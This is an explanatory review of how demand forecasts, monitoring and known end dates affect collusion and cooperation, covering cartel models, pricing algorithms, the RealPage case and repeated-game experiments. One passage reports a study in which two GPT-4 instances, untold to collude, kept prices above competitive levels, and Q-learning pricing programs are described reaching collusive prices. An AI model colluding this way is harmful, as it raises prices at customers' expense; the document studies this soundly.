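Forecasts can also undermine cooperation outside cartels. Kloosterman (2015), in *Public information in Markov games*, studied players who face a sequence of different games. Each new game is random, with probabilities that depend on the current game, and the players see public signals about future games. Kloosterman proved that, under a condition on the curvature of payoffs, more informative signals never add equilibrium payoffs at any fixed δ and may remove some.

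The theorem applies to strongly symmetric equilibria, in which all players act alike after every history, even during a punishment. Under a stricter curvature condition, it also applies to all subgame-perfect equilibria, in which every threat is credible. When the original condition fails, worse signals can still allow higher payoffs, but only at some values of δ.

A simple case shows how curvature can make forecasting reduce cooperation. Suppose two partners choose a level of cooperation, c, which is also each partner's payoff. The temptation to defect is c², so it grows faster and faster as cooperation deepens. The expected future loss from defecting is 1 if bad times lie ahead and 9 if good times do, and the two are equally likely. Partners who know which lies ahead can sustain a level of 1 before bad times and 3 before good ones, an average of 2. Partners who don't know face an expected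 loss of 5 every time and can sustain √5, or about 2.24.

If the temptation were c, the average level would be 5 with or without the forecast. If it were √c, which grows more slowly as c rises, the forecast would help, because the partners could sustain levels of 1 and 81, an average of 41, instead of a steady 25.

Forecasts also tend to reduce the profits of two sellers colluding on price, for a related reason. The profit each seller can sustain rises with the expected future loss from undercutting, but only until it reaches the full-price profit. A forecast that raises the expected loss beyond that point adds no profit, while one that lowers it below that point forces the cartel to cut prices.

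Kloosterman's theorem points in the opposite direction from Kandori's, which says that better public monitoring never removes an equilibrium payoff. The kind of equilibrium does not explain the difference, because *On the Value of Information Structures in Stochastic Games* (Kim and Obara, 2023) shows that better monitoring enlarges the set of payoffs for very patient players even in strongly symmetric equilibria.

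The timing of the information explains it. Parties can agree to ignore an extra signal about past conduct, because if only one party responds to it, that party departs from what the others expect and gains nothing.

An agreement to ignore a forecast is much harder to keep, because each party can secretly use the forecast to choose when to defect. Without a forecast, the sellers in the first example can sustain cooperation if the expected future loss from defecting is at least as large as the average temptation, which is 1. At a δ of 0.55 the loss is 1.22, so they can. With perfect forecasts, the loss must be at least as large as the temptation in every period, not just on average. It exceeds the temptation of 0.5 in bad periods but falls short of the 1.5 in good ones, so sellers would gain by defecting in good periods.

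### Do people and programs respond as predicted?

Kloosterman's *Cooperation in stochastic games* (2019) reports a laboratory experiment in which subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs changed at random, so whether cooperation could be an equilibrium depended partly on what they expected of later rounds. Once subjects had enough experience, they cooperated more in the versions where those expectations favoured cooperation. But their partner's past actions influenced them in ways the theory does not predict, and they often kept cooperating after reaching a game in which cooperation could no longer be an equilibrium.

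That persistence would weaken the effect of a forecast, because someone who learns that defection now pays may still cooperate with a partner who has behaved well. But we can't infer from the experiment how a firm or government would act if it employed analysts to find the best moment to defect.

Ye tested pricing programs that have no such loyalty. They used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation. After every round, the program updates the entry for the action it just took. Two identical programs competed in the market with full prices of 5 and 3, choosing among 11 prices from 0 to 5. Each received the current demand and both sellers' previous prices as inputs. The programs chose prices at random at first, then relied increasingly on their tables. Ye ran 1,000 simulations for each of 40 values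 of δ from 0.60 to 0.99. On average, the programs took about 2.3 million rounds to settle on a strategy.

In theory, a δ above 0.595 is enough to sustain the full price in both good and bad periods. The programs did not reach this outcome even at a δ of 0.96. The most common result, in 49% of runs, was a single price across both kinds of period, averaging 2.66. These runs earned 81% of the highest possible profit. In another 28% of runs, prices were higher in good periods.

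Ye then forced one program to undercut the other by the smallest possible step. In the runs with a single price, the undercutting was profitable 31% of the time in good periods and 17% in bad ones. The incentive to undercut was stronger in good periods, as Rotemberg and Saloner predicted, but the other program's response usually made undercutting unprofitable.

At a δ of 0.76 the programs behaved more like Rotemberg and Saloner's cartel. In 49% of runs the price was lower in good periods, averaging about 1.05 compared with 2.11 in bad ones. The incentives in Rotemberg and Saloner's theory don't explain this pattern, because the theory predicts no price cuts at that level of patience. These runs were also not in equilibrium, since undercutting was profitable about 55% of the time.

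Ye also varied which programs could see demand. The table gives each seller's average profit in the most common kind of outcome.

| Who sees current demand | δ = 0.96 | δ = 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither seller | 7.02 | 3.63 |
| Both sellers | 6.92 | 3.38 |
| One seller | 6.63 | 1.92 |

Shared knowledge of demand lowered profits by 1.4% at the higher δ and 6.9% at the lower one. The direction fits the theory, but the effect is small. Ye describes the sellers as better off when both see demand, but these profits suggest the opposite. The damage was much greater when only one seller knew demand. If the informed seller cuts its price because demand is high, the uninformed one treats the cut as a defection and retaliates. At a δ of 0.76, this kept both sellers' prices low whether demand was high or low.

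Prices also depended on what the programs stored in memory. They stored the last prices but not the demand that went with them, so they could not distinguish a high price in a boom from the same price in a slump. When Ye added past demand to their memory, prices were higher in good periods in 57% of runs, as the theory predicts for patient sellers.

### Saving a one-time advantage

A cartel member can undercut its partners in any period, but some other defections use up the means of carrying them out. A government that has secretly found a flaw in another's computer systems may be able to exploit it only once, because the target will then repair it. Robert Axelrod analysed when to use such means in a 1979 article, *The Rational Timing of Surprise*. Axelrod and Iliev adapted his model to computer attacks in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014).

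In their model, a party knows what is at stake this year but knows only the probabilities for later years. Its advantage has a persistence, π, which is the chance that it survives another year if the party does not use it. It also has a stealth, σ, which is the chance that it survives if the party does. The party's policy is to use the advantage whenever the stakes reach some threshold. If this happens in a share h of years, with average stakes of G in those years, the advantage is worth

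V = h(G + δσV) + (1 − h)δπV.

The first term covers the years in which the party uses the advantage and the second those in which it waits. Here δ reflects only impatience, because π and σ already cover the risk of losing the advantage. Solving for V gives

V = hG / [1 − δπ + hδ(π − σ)].

If the stakes this year are s, using the advantage is worth s + δσV and waiting is worth δπV. The party should therefore act when

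s ≥ δ(π − σ)V.

As in the incentive constraint, the party acts once its immediate gain is at least as large as the future value it expects to lose. The model leaves out retaliation, which would raise the threshold further.

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, δ is 0.9, and using the advantage cuts its chance of survival from 80% to 40%. The party should then use it at stakes of 3 or more, and V is 5.77. If the advantage is certain to survive when unused and has a 50% chance when used, the party should wait for stakes of at least 4. If an unused advantage has only a 10% chance of surviving, the party should use it at once, whatever the stakes. Rare but very large stakes also favour waiting. If the possible stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with the original survival chances, the party should act only on the three highest.

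Forecasts matter because a party that cannot judge the stakes has little reason to wait. For example, a party might have an advantage that it can use only once, in any year it chooses, with a δ of 0.9 and stakes that are 3 or 1 with equal chance each year. Using the advantage immediately is worth 2 on average. Waiting for a "high" forecast of precision ρ is worth (1 + 2ρ)/1.1, which is more than 2 only if ρ exceeds 0.6. With a less precise forecast, the party does better to act at once, whether the stakes that year are high or low, than to wait for a "high" forecast.

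Looking further ahead also changes when a party acts, but it adds less value than knowing the present stakes. With stakes from 1 to 6 and the same one-time advantage, a party that knows only this year's stakes waits for a 5 or a 6. If it also knows next year's, it holds back at 5 when a 6 is coming, but acts at 4 when next year's stakes are no higher. Knowing this year's stakes raises the value of the advantage from 3.5 to 4.58, and knowing next year's as well raises it only to 4.66.

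Better forecasting can therefore make a party look more trustworthy in ordinary times and its eventual defection more damaging. Axelrod and Iliev warn potential targets not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when stakes are low or moderate, because an attacker may be saving its best tools.

The case studies fit the model to different degrees. Stuxnet, the computer worm that disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, relied on four previously unknown software flaws. Any of these might have been repaired at any time, so its persistence was probably low. Its designers also made it stealthy, and it escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were high too, so early use was the best choice under the model, and Stuxnet was apparently used early.

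Axelrod and Iliev use China's halt to rare-earth exports in September 2010 as an example of acting too soon. China, which supplied 97% of the world's rare-earth exports, stopped shipments during a dispute over a fishing captain whom Japan had detained. Japan released him within three days. Afterwards Japan, the United States and others invested in production elsewhere, which made the same threat less effective in future. Axelrod and Iliev argue that China should have waited for higher stakes, because its dominance would probably have lasted for years if it had not used it. They did not estimate persistence, stealth or the distribution of stakes for any of these cases, so their verdict depends on their judgment of what China could have expected.

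## Cartels and pricing software, where both effects are measured

Axelrod and Iliev had to judge from outside what a government could have expected when it used an advantage or saved it. Cartels, in which sellers cooperate at their customers' expense, leave better evidence. Their prices show when the cooperation holds and when it fails, and investigators who break up a cartel often obtain minutes, bids and sales figures. Economists can use these to estimate how much a member stood to gain or lose by cheating.

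In pricing software, the same demand forecast can help a seller work out whether a rival has cheated and when its own cheating would be profitable.

### One forecast, two effects

Martin and Rasch model two effects of demand forecasts on cartels, which they call the monitoring effect and the poaching effect. The monitoring effect is that a forecast helps members tell secret cheating from weak demand, which the firms in Green and Porter's model cannot do. The poaching effect is that a forecast of high demand makes undercutting more tempting.

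In Martin and Rasch's numerical example, two firms agree to charge 1, the most any customer will pay. Each customer buys one unit in a good period and nothing in a bad one. Good and bad periods are equally likely, and both firms receive the same forecast, which is right with probability ρ. Half of the customers are loyal to one firm or the other. The other half buy from the cheapest firm they know of, but to win them a firm must cut its price slightly and spend 0.2 on promotion.

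After a "high" forecast, a firm expects ρ/2 if it keeps to the agreement and 0.75ρ − 0.2 if it undercuts. The temptation to undercut is therefore 0.25ρ − 0.2, which is positive only if ρ is above 0.8. After a "low" forecast, a firm never gains by undercutting.

The firms therefore start a price war only when a "high" forecast is followed by no sales. If a firm cheats after a "high" forecast, a price war is certain. If both are honest, a war still breaks out with probability 1 − ρ, because the forecast may be wrong. Cheating thus raises the probability of a war by ρ, and the war deters cheating if ρ times its cost to a firm equals the temptation. Since half of all forecasts are "high", false alarms cost each firm an average per period of

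½ × [(1 − ρ)/ρ] × (0.25ρ − 0.2).

Better forecasts shrink the term in square brackets, which is the monitoring effect, and raise the term in round brackets, which is the poaching effect. The cost is zero at a precision of 0.8, where nobody is tempted, and at 1, where there are no false alarms.

| Forecast precision (ρ) | Temptation after "high" | Chance of a false alarm after "high" | Average profit per firm |
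|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 20% | 0.2500 |
| 0.85 | 0.0125 | 15% | 0.2489 |
| 0.89 | 0.0225 | 11% | 0.2486 |
| 0.95 | 0.0375 | 5% | 0.2490 |
| 1.00 | 0.0500 | 0% | 0.2500 |

Profit falls and then rises as forecasts become more precise, but in this example the lowest point is only about 0.6% below the highest. Precision has more effect on whether impatient firms can collude. Collusion requires a δ of at least 2/(1 + 2ρ), which is 0.77 at a precision of 0.8 and 0.67 at a precision of 1. Firms with a δ of 0.70 can collude only if their forecasts are right at least 93% of the time. If the firms could see each other's prices, a δ of 0.67 would be enough at any precision, and better forecasts would not change their profit.

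Martin and Rasch assume that undercutting leaves the other firm with no sales, which is doubtful because its loyal customers would still buy from it. A firm that sold half its usual amount would know that its rival had cheated. If every customer is willing to switch, this problem disappears, and profit still falls before it rises. Martin and Rasch also point out that real firms would receive different forecasts, and that their model does not explain how much firms would invest in forecasting.

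Information about demand can also weaken deterrence by giving cheats an excuse. *How Demand Information Can Destabilize a Cartel* models two sellers who receive noisy public signals about demand. They can avoid a price war when the signals indicate low demand, which makes collusion more profitable. But a cheat may also escape punishment if the signals wrongly indicate low demand. In some cases the second effect is larger, and the signals make collusion impossible.

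O'Connor and Wilson (2019), in *Reduced Demand Uncertainty and the Sustainability of Collusion*, model a market in which two independent slumps can strike in any period. Either one reduces demand, and both together leave no customers. Software lets sellers foresee one of the slumps but not the other. If the software rules that slump out, a seller with no sales knows that its rival has cheated. Sellers can also charge more when they know the slump won't occur and less when they know it will. But they learn when undercutting would be most profitable, too.

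The last effect can end collusion. Suppose δ is 0.7 and customers buy 10 − p units in a normal period and 5 − p after one slump. The foreseeable slump occurs in 80% of periods and the other in 10%. Without the software, the sellers can collude at the single price that earns them the most. With the software, they would like to charge 4.75 in periods without the foreseeable slump. A seller that undercuts this price gains 11.3 immediately and loses at most 10.5 in future profit, so the agreement fails.

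O'Connor and Wilson calculated outcomes for almost four million combinations of demand, patience and slump probabilities. On average, the software raised the sellers' profits by about 6% and lowered consumer surplus by about 4%, though these averages depend on the combinations they chose. Foreseeing a slump tended to end collusion when the foreseeable slump was much more likely than the unforeseeable one, and to make collusion possible when it was much less likely.

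These calculations assumed that the sellers always aim for the most profitable price. When O'Connor and Wilson let them agree on lower prices, the software no longer ended collusion in any of the cases. In the example above, the sellers could keep colluding by charging about 2.5 instead of 4.75. Customers would still gain in some of these cases, because the sellers have to charge less. Rotemberg and Saloner's cartel likewise keeps colluding in booms by charging less than the most profitable price.

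### Hiding the forecast from the members

A cartel can also protect itself by keeping its members from knowing when demand is high. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) models a software supplier that sees current demand and sellers that do not. The supplier decides what to tell the sellers and recommends a price to maximize their joint profit. Every seller receives the same message and can see past prices.

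The best policy is a cutoff. If demand is below the cutoff, the software reveals the level of demand and recommends the full price. If demand is above the cutoff, the software reveals only that and recommends the best single price for all such periods. A seller then knows that demand is fairly high but not whether this is the rare period in which undercutting would be profitable. The seller compares the expected future loss with the average gain from undercutting across all these periods, and the supplier sets the cutoff so that the average gain is just low enough to deter undercutting.

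In some of the concealed periods, demand is only moderately high, and the cartel loses some profit because the recommended price is too high. In return, it can hold that price in booms, when sellers would undercut it if they knew the true demand.

The market that Ye later simulated, with full prices of 5 in good periods and 3 in bad ones, shows how much secrecy can be worth. Because there are only two kinds of period, the software has to conceal some bad periods at random. At a δ of 0.55, software with perfect forecasts would announce about two-thirds of the bad periods and recommend a price of 3 in them. In all other periods it would recommend about 4.5 without revealing whether the period is good or bad. About three-quarters of these periods are good, too few to make undercutting worthwhile.

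| Forecast precision (ρ) | Joint profit if sellers see every forecast | Joint profit with selective disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.75 | 15.8 | 16.2 |
| 0.90 | 13.2 | 16.4 |
| 1.00 | 11.6 | 16.5 |

More accurate forecasts lower the cartel's profit in the middle column and raise it in the last. Customers' average surplus moves the opposite way, from 10 without forecasts to about 19 if the sellers see perfect forecasts, or to about 9.3 if the software discloses them selectively.

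Miklós-Thal and Tucker described their results as "somewhat reassuring" for antitrust authorities, because accurate forecasts could force a cartel to cut its prices. That reassurance depends on sellers seeing everything the software predicts. A software supplier that wants to protect the cartel will withhold the forecasts that would lead to price cuts.

Sugaya and Wolitzky found exceptions in their own model. If costs vary instead of demand, better information helps customers, at least with the simple demand curve they use. The average price stays the same, but customers gain when prices follow costs because they buy more when the price is low. If the sellers' products differ, it may be best to reveal the highest levels of demand and accept lower prices in those periods. When high demand tends to persist, the software should reveal less after a good period, because the sellers already expect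 another one.

The model also leaves out the decision to buy the software and competitors who do not use it. A supplier that profits from selling software may care more about how much its customers out-earn non-users than about their total profit. The model also assumes that the supplier must send all sellers the same message.

The idea that a cartel gains from silence is not new. In *Silence is golden*, one randomly chosen firm knows current demand in each period. The cartel is extremely unstable if that firm shares the information with its partners, but it can be as stable as it would be with constant demand if the firm keeps the information to itself.

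Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) showed in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* that a cartel can sometimes also earn more when its members keep their actions and results private from one another, because better information helps firms find more profitable ways to cheat. The finding weakens a common legal defence. Wolitzky told MIT News that firms under investigation argue that they cannot have been colluding because they shared so little information.

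Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner (2026) report in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* that when one bidding ring for public contracts worried about defection, it kept the chosen winner's bid secret from the members who had agreed to lose. Suppose the work costs 80 and the chosen winner will bid 100. A member who knows this can bid just under 100 and gain almost 20. If the winner instead picks a bid at random between 90 and 100, a cheating member does best by bidding 90, which gains 10. Random bidding therefore halves the gain from cheating but reduces the winner's average profit only from 20 to 15. Kawai and colleagues fitted their model to the ring's bids and estimated that randomizing may have raised its profits by about 56%.

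Other cartels have limited what their members could learn. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a Japanese contractors' cooperative whose director collected every bidder's copy of the detailed plans for its largest project, to make it harder for members to estimate the cost and undercut the chosen winner. They also describe a graphite cartel whose representatives passed around a calculator at meetings, each secretly adding their own firm's sales. Each firm could work out its own market share from the total, but not the sales of any single rival.

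If information helps cartels, regulators might try to degrade it. *Too Noisy to Collude* (Zhang, 2025) proposes adding random noise to the pooled data that pricing software uses. In the model, firms use the software to estimate their rivals' demand, and they gradually move towards a common price. Noise slows this process, but too much of it harms honest firms and their customers, so Zhang derives limits on how much a regulator should add.

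The firms in Zhang's model care only about current profit and never punish each other, so the model cannot show whether noise would break a cartel's incentive constraint. In the example above, the effect of noise depends on what the software does with its forecasts. Noise that reduced the forecasts' precision from 1 to 0.75 would cut the cartel's profit from 16.5 to 16.2 under selective disclosure. If the software passed every forecast on to the sellers, the same noise would raise the profit from 11.6 to 15.8.

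### Evidence from experiments and markets

Laboratory experiments can vary knowledge of demand and knowledge of rivals' actions separately. *The Role of Demand Information and Monitoring on Tacit Collusion* (Rojas, 2012) did so in repeated games based on the models of Green and Porter and of Rotemberg and Saloner. According to Rojas's slides on an earlier version of the paper, the subjects played identical firms that sold the same product and chose quantities while demand changed at random.

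Subjects who knew the next period's demand and could see their rivals' actions behaved as Rotemberg and Saloner predicted. Collusion fell sharply when they expected unusually large demand and returned to a high level afterwards. This is direct evidence that people use forecasts to time defection. But demand information also seemed to support collusion more than monitoring did, especially among experienced subjects. An earlier version of the study tentatively ranked monitoring first, so it is uncertain which of the two supports collusion more.

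In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions, hoping to increase competition. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Baltzer Overgaard found that average prices for those grades rose by 15–20% within a year. They concluded that neither a business upturn nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the rise, and preferred the explanation that publication weakened competition by making secret discounts visible. The published figures described past transactions rather than future demand, so the case is evidence about monitoring, not about the timing of defection. But the study compares prices before and after a single change, so something else may have contributed to the rise.

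The spread of pricing software among German petrol stations gives a larger sample. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu did not know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. Struggling stations may be more likely to buy software, so the researchers used adoption by other stations of the same brand to isolate the software's effect.

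In their 2020 working paper, adopting the software raised margins by about 9% on average, but only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted it and rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted. This suggests that the programs gradually learned not to compete, because better demand estimates alone should also have raised margins at stations without competitors.

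German stations had reported their price changes to a public database since 2013, so rivals' prices were visible before the software spread. The increase therefore cannot come simply from seeing prices that had been secret. Faster reactions, better demand predictions and learning how a rival responds could all have contributed, but the study cannot separate their effects.

The international vitamin cartels of the 1990s show what happens when the expected future loss shrinks. Mitsuru Igami and Takuo Sugaya used records from American courts and European agencies to estimate the incentive constraint for several of them. For each, they compared the profit from continuing to collude with the profit from cheating, given the demand and outside supply that members could expect.

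Producers outside the vitamin C cartel, mainly in China, were expanding. If the cartel kept its output down, it would lose more and more customers to them, so its future was worth less to its members. Igami and Sugaya estimated that the incentive to collude had probably become negative by 1995, when the cartel collapsed. In the cartels for vitamins A and E and beta carotene, the incentive stayed positive until prosecutors ended them in 1999. This is evidence about expected future profits, R − P in the incentive constraint, but it does not show how a more accurate forecast would have changed the outcome, because Igami and Sugaya had to reconstruct what the firms expected.

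Language models can collude without training in pricing. In a 2024 paper, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 compete on price for 300 rounds. Each received past prices and its own sales figures, and neither was told to collude. Prices settled above the competitive level, and small changes in the instructions had a large effect on them. Prices were higher when the instructions included a warning against actions that undermine profitability than when they included a reminder that a lower price usually wins more sales. The models' written plans often included avoiding price wars, and the researchers found that this contributed to the high prices.

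According to Zhang's review, Keppo and colleagues found in 2025 that such collusion persists in some settings but breaks down in others, depending on whether the competing models differ in sophistication or access to data. The GPT-4 experiment shows that two programs can reach high prices when monitoring is nearly perfect. It does not measure the benefit of better monitoring or the harm from forecasting the temptation to cheat, because both programs saw every past price and underlying demand did not vary.

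### RealPage

The best-documented case of a shared pricing program concerns American apartment rents. RealPage sells software that collects data on rents and occupancy from competing landlords, much of it private, and recommends a rent for each apartment. Sugaya and Wolitzky argue that the company resembles the supplier in their model because it knows more about demand than its clients, does not pass on the detailed data, and discourages them from departing from its recommendations.

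Landlords, for instance, could accept recommendations in bulk but had to reject them one at a time, and a RealPage adviser could challenge a rejection. These obstacles relax the incentive constraint directly by making undercutting harder. Sugaya and Wolitzky concede that they have no direct evidence that RealPage withholds data to reduce the temptation to undercut. A landlord's client who asked for figures on specific competitors was told that RealPage made the data anonymous because of the risk of collusion.

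The rent data are consistent with several explanations. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim compared buildings that used pricing software with buildings that did not. Sugaya and Wolitzky report that, in this comparison, users charged much lower rents during the financial crisis and modestly higher rents in other years, with little or no difference on average. Selective disclosure would produce this pattern if the software gave precise information in slumps and vague information in booms. But landlords who simply knew more about demand would also cut rents sooner in a slump.

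Calder-Wang and Kim also found that users' rents fit a model of joint profit maximization better than one in which each landlord maximizes its own profit. This is stronger evidence of coordination, but it depends on their model of the market. RealPage's clients account for about a tenth of American rental apartments, and pricing software covers a majority of apartment buildings in only 18% of the local market segments in the study. Sugaya and Wolitzky's model leaves out competition from landlords who don't use the software.

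A sharper test would estimate the full price at each level of demand and compare it with actual rents. If RealPage discloses information selectively, rents should be above the full price when demand is moderately high and below it in the strongest booms. Better information alone would not produce that pattern.

The legal cases depend on whether using the same software amounts to an agreement. In 2023 a federal court in Tennessee let tenants' claims against RealPage and landlords go ahead. It reasoned that landlords would not normally give private data to a company that advises their competitors, or raise rents while leaving apartments empty, unless they were acting together. The ruling did not decide whether they had colluded. Courts in Nevada and New Jersey rejected similar claims about hotel software, partly because the hotels had adopted it years apart and had not shared data directly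 with each other.

The US Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024. Zhang notes that the department has reached a proposed settlement with Greystar, the country's largest landlord. In 2025 the department proposed a settlement with RealPage, and Sugaya and Wolitzky still described it as a proposal in January 2026. It would stop RealPage from basing its rent recommendations on competitors' rents from the previous 12 months or on its private market surveys. It would also ban features that push landlords to accept the recommendations or that favour rent increases over cuts.

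In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, both kinds of restriction would hurt a cartel, because less accurate data would lower its profit and making recommended prices easier to reject would make undercutting more tempting. The terms would not require RealPage to show landlords its forecasts, although in the same model full disclosure forces a cartel to cut prices in booms.

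## Knowing when the relationship will end

The vitamin C cartel collapsed once its members expected to gain too little from continuing it. Cooperation can fail for the same reason in any relationship that the parties expect to end. Sometimes they know the end date from the start, as when a treaty has an expiry date or a researcher tells a language model how many rounds it will play. Otherwise they have to predict it, and a party with a good predictive model may do so early enough to act on it.

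### Reasoning back from the last round

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 exactly ten times, and both know this. Both defect in round 10 because there is no later round in which to punish defection. Each expects the other to defect in round 10 whatever happens in round 9, so neither can deter defection in round 9 by threatening to retaliate, and both defect then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, known as backward induction, leads both players to defect from the first round and earn 10 each, instead of the 30 each would earn if both always cooperated. It applies to any finite number of rounds that both players know in advance.

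Now suppose the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round. It still lasts ten rounds on average, but the players don't know in advance which round will be the last, so they can't reason backward from it. In any round they reach, they can expect nine more. If they discount future payoffs only because the game might end, their δ is 0.9, far above the 1/2 that cooperation requires.

A forecast of the end makes the random game more like the fixed one. If both players learn the exact date a few rounds in advance, backward induction leads them to defect from then on. Until then they can still cooperate if δ is at least 1/2, because the chance of another round without the news is still δ. An earlier forecast therefore means they lose more rounds of cooperation.

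| Rounds of warning, including the last round | Average rounds of cooperation at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| 1 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 3.5 |
| Exact date known from the start | 0 |

Knowing roughly when a relationship will end can damage cooperation as much as knowing the exact date. If two contractors know that their project will end between its eighth and twelfth month, they know that month 12 will be the last if they reach it. Backward induction can start from that month and continue back to the first.

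Cooperation can survive forecasts of the last round if they are wrong often enough. Suppose that before each round both players hear a forecast of whether it will be the last, which is right with probability ρ. If there is another round, a player who has defected loses an average of 20 in total, at 2 per round for ten rounds. A player who hears a "last" forecast should therefore still cooperate if the chance of another round is at least 10%. Because only one round in ten is the last, the chance of another round after a "last" forecast is still 32% when forecasts are right 95% of the time. Cooperation after a "last" forecast fails only when ρ exceeds 98.8%. At a δ of 0.6, where the game lasts only 2.5 rounds on average, it fails when ρ exceeds 69%.

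The result also depends on who has the forecast. If only A knows the date, A does best to cooperate until the last round and then defect, for a payoff of 5. Even if B knows that A will do this, B still gains by cooperating at a δ of 0.9, because it expects A to exploit it in only one round out of ten. The two therefore cooperate in every round but the last, however early A learns the date. If both know the date five rounds ahead, they lose up to five rounds of cooperation.

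### Doubt about the other player

Backward induction assumes that both players care only about their own payoffs and that each is sure the other reasons the same way. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a little doubt about this can restore much of the cooperation.

To see why, suppose A thinks that B will either play grim trigger for all ten rounds or always defect. If A plays grim trigger too, it gets 30 against grim trigger and 9 against constant defection. If A always defects, it gets 14 and 10 respectively. Cooperating is better if the chance that B plays grim trigger is more than 1/17, about 6%. In a four-round game, the chance would have to be more than 20%.

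This gives a selfish B a reason to cooperate as well. While B cooperates, A cannot tell B from a real grim-trigger player, and B gains from A's cooperation. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) explains that the selfish players in the 1982 model cooperate for this reason and defect only as the end approaches.

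Better prediction of people's character could remove the doubt that sustains cooperation when the last round is known. Suppose 10% of players are committed to grim trigger and the rest are selfish. Without further information, a 10% chance of facing a committed player is enough to make it worthwhile for a selfish player to start by cooperating. If both members of each pair then learn from a model's predictions which kind of player the other is, the 81% of pairs made up of two selfish players have no reason to cooperate in any round. A selfish player who meets a committed one will cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth.

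### What people do when they know the end

Dal Bó compared random endings with fixed ones of the same expected length. Students cooperated 38% of the time when a die roll gave a 75% chance of another round, so that games lasted four rounds on average, but 21% of the time when every game lasted exactly four rounds. The gap appeared in the first round (46% against 35%) and was wider by the fourth (35% against 11%). Students cooperated about as rarely in the known last round as in single-round games. Economics students, who may have known the theory, cooperated 14% of the time in the fixed four-round games, compared with 24% for other students. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant when the ending was random.

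A more direct test gave players the equivalent of a perfect forecast one round ahead. In *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, Reuben and Suetens (2011) had pairs of players at Tilburg University move one after the other. Each round had a 60% chance of being followed by another. In each round, players made one choice in case the game continued and another in case that round was the last. The second mover could also make each choice depend on what the first mover did. Players cooperated 48% of the time if the game was to continue and 15% if it was not.

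Reuben and Suetens found that 33% of second movers' strategies returned the first mover's cooperation only when the game would continue, which they call reputation building. Only 6% also returned cooperation in the last round and did not reward defection. Reputation building accounted for 57% of second movers' cooperative choices. With the payoffs used, cooperation between purely selfish players required a δ of 0.61, just above the actual 0.60. Reputation building was therefore profitable if as few as 2.8% of first movers were true reciprocators. The main version of the experiment had only 30 pairs, and each pair played a single repeated game, so it provides little evidence about what people learn.

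People defect earlier as they gain experience. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reports a reanalysis of five earlier experiments and a new one in which students played 20 or 30 repeated games of four or eight rounds, with a new partner for each game. Most players came to use threshold strategies, in which they cooperated up to a chosen round as long as their partner did, and defected from then on. In the games of eight or more rounds, fewer than half of players fitted such a strategy in their first game. By the last game, more than three-quarters did in all but one version.

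Threshold strategies allow cooperation to unravel. If B plans to defect from round 8, A's best reply is to defect from round 7, which earns 5 instead of 3 in that round and loses nothing in later rounds. B's best reply is then to defect from round 6, and so on back to the first round. In the eight-round version with the most favourable payoffs, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved one round earlier for every ten games played, excluding pairs that failed in round 1.

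Average cooperation can hide this process. Beginners often switch between cooperating and defecting. As they learn to use a threshold, they stop defecting in early rounds, so early cooperation rises even while late cooperation falls. In the same eight-round version, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90%. Embrey and colleagues argue that this explains why earlier experiments seemed to disagree about whether people learn to reason backwards.

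They also tested whether long games encourage cooperation because people find it hard to reason backward through many rounds. They compared four-round games with favourable payoffs to eight-round games with unfavourable ones, choosing the payoffs so that players needed the same confidence in their partner to risk cooperating. First-round cooperation was about the same in both, mostly between 40% and 60%. Longer games therefore seem to encourage cooperation mainly because it is worth more in them.

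### Why unravelling is slow and may stop

Thresholds fall only as fast as players learn to expect their partners' defection. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, measured those expectations by paying subjects to estimate accurately how likely their partner was to cooperate in the current round. Some games lasted exactly eight rounds, while others had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, subjects put the chance of cooperation in the eighth at less than 60% if the end was fixed and more than 95% if it was random. They were clearly looking ahead, since their partner had cooperated in all seven rounds in both cases.

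But subjects' forecasts were too optimistic near a known end. Among pairs that had cooperated until then, subjects foresaw only about 60% of the drop in cooperation between the sixth and seventh rounds. For 80% of subjects, the best strategy given their beliefs was more cooperative than the best strategy given how others actually played. Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that this optimism slows unravelling. If so, a tool that corrected it would speed unravelling, though the experiment did not test one.

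Embrey and colleagues simulated further play based on how each subject appeared to learn, and their results suggest that unravelling can take a very long time. In the most favourable version, some cooperation remained in the early rounds after 1,000 games, though it was still declining. When they simulated the same learners with the less favourable payoffs, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games.

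Laboratory sessions are too short to check such predictions, so Mao and colleagues recruited people online for 20 weekdays. The 94 who finished played up to 400 ten-round games with randomly assigned, anonymous partners. The payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 1. For about a week, the first defection came earlier and earlier, as in previous experiments. After day 7, the daily changes were no longer statistically significant. Overall cooperation stayed above 84% throughout.

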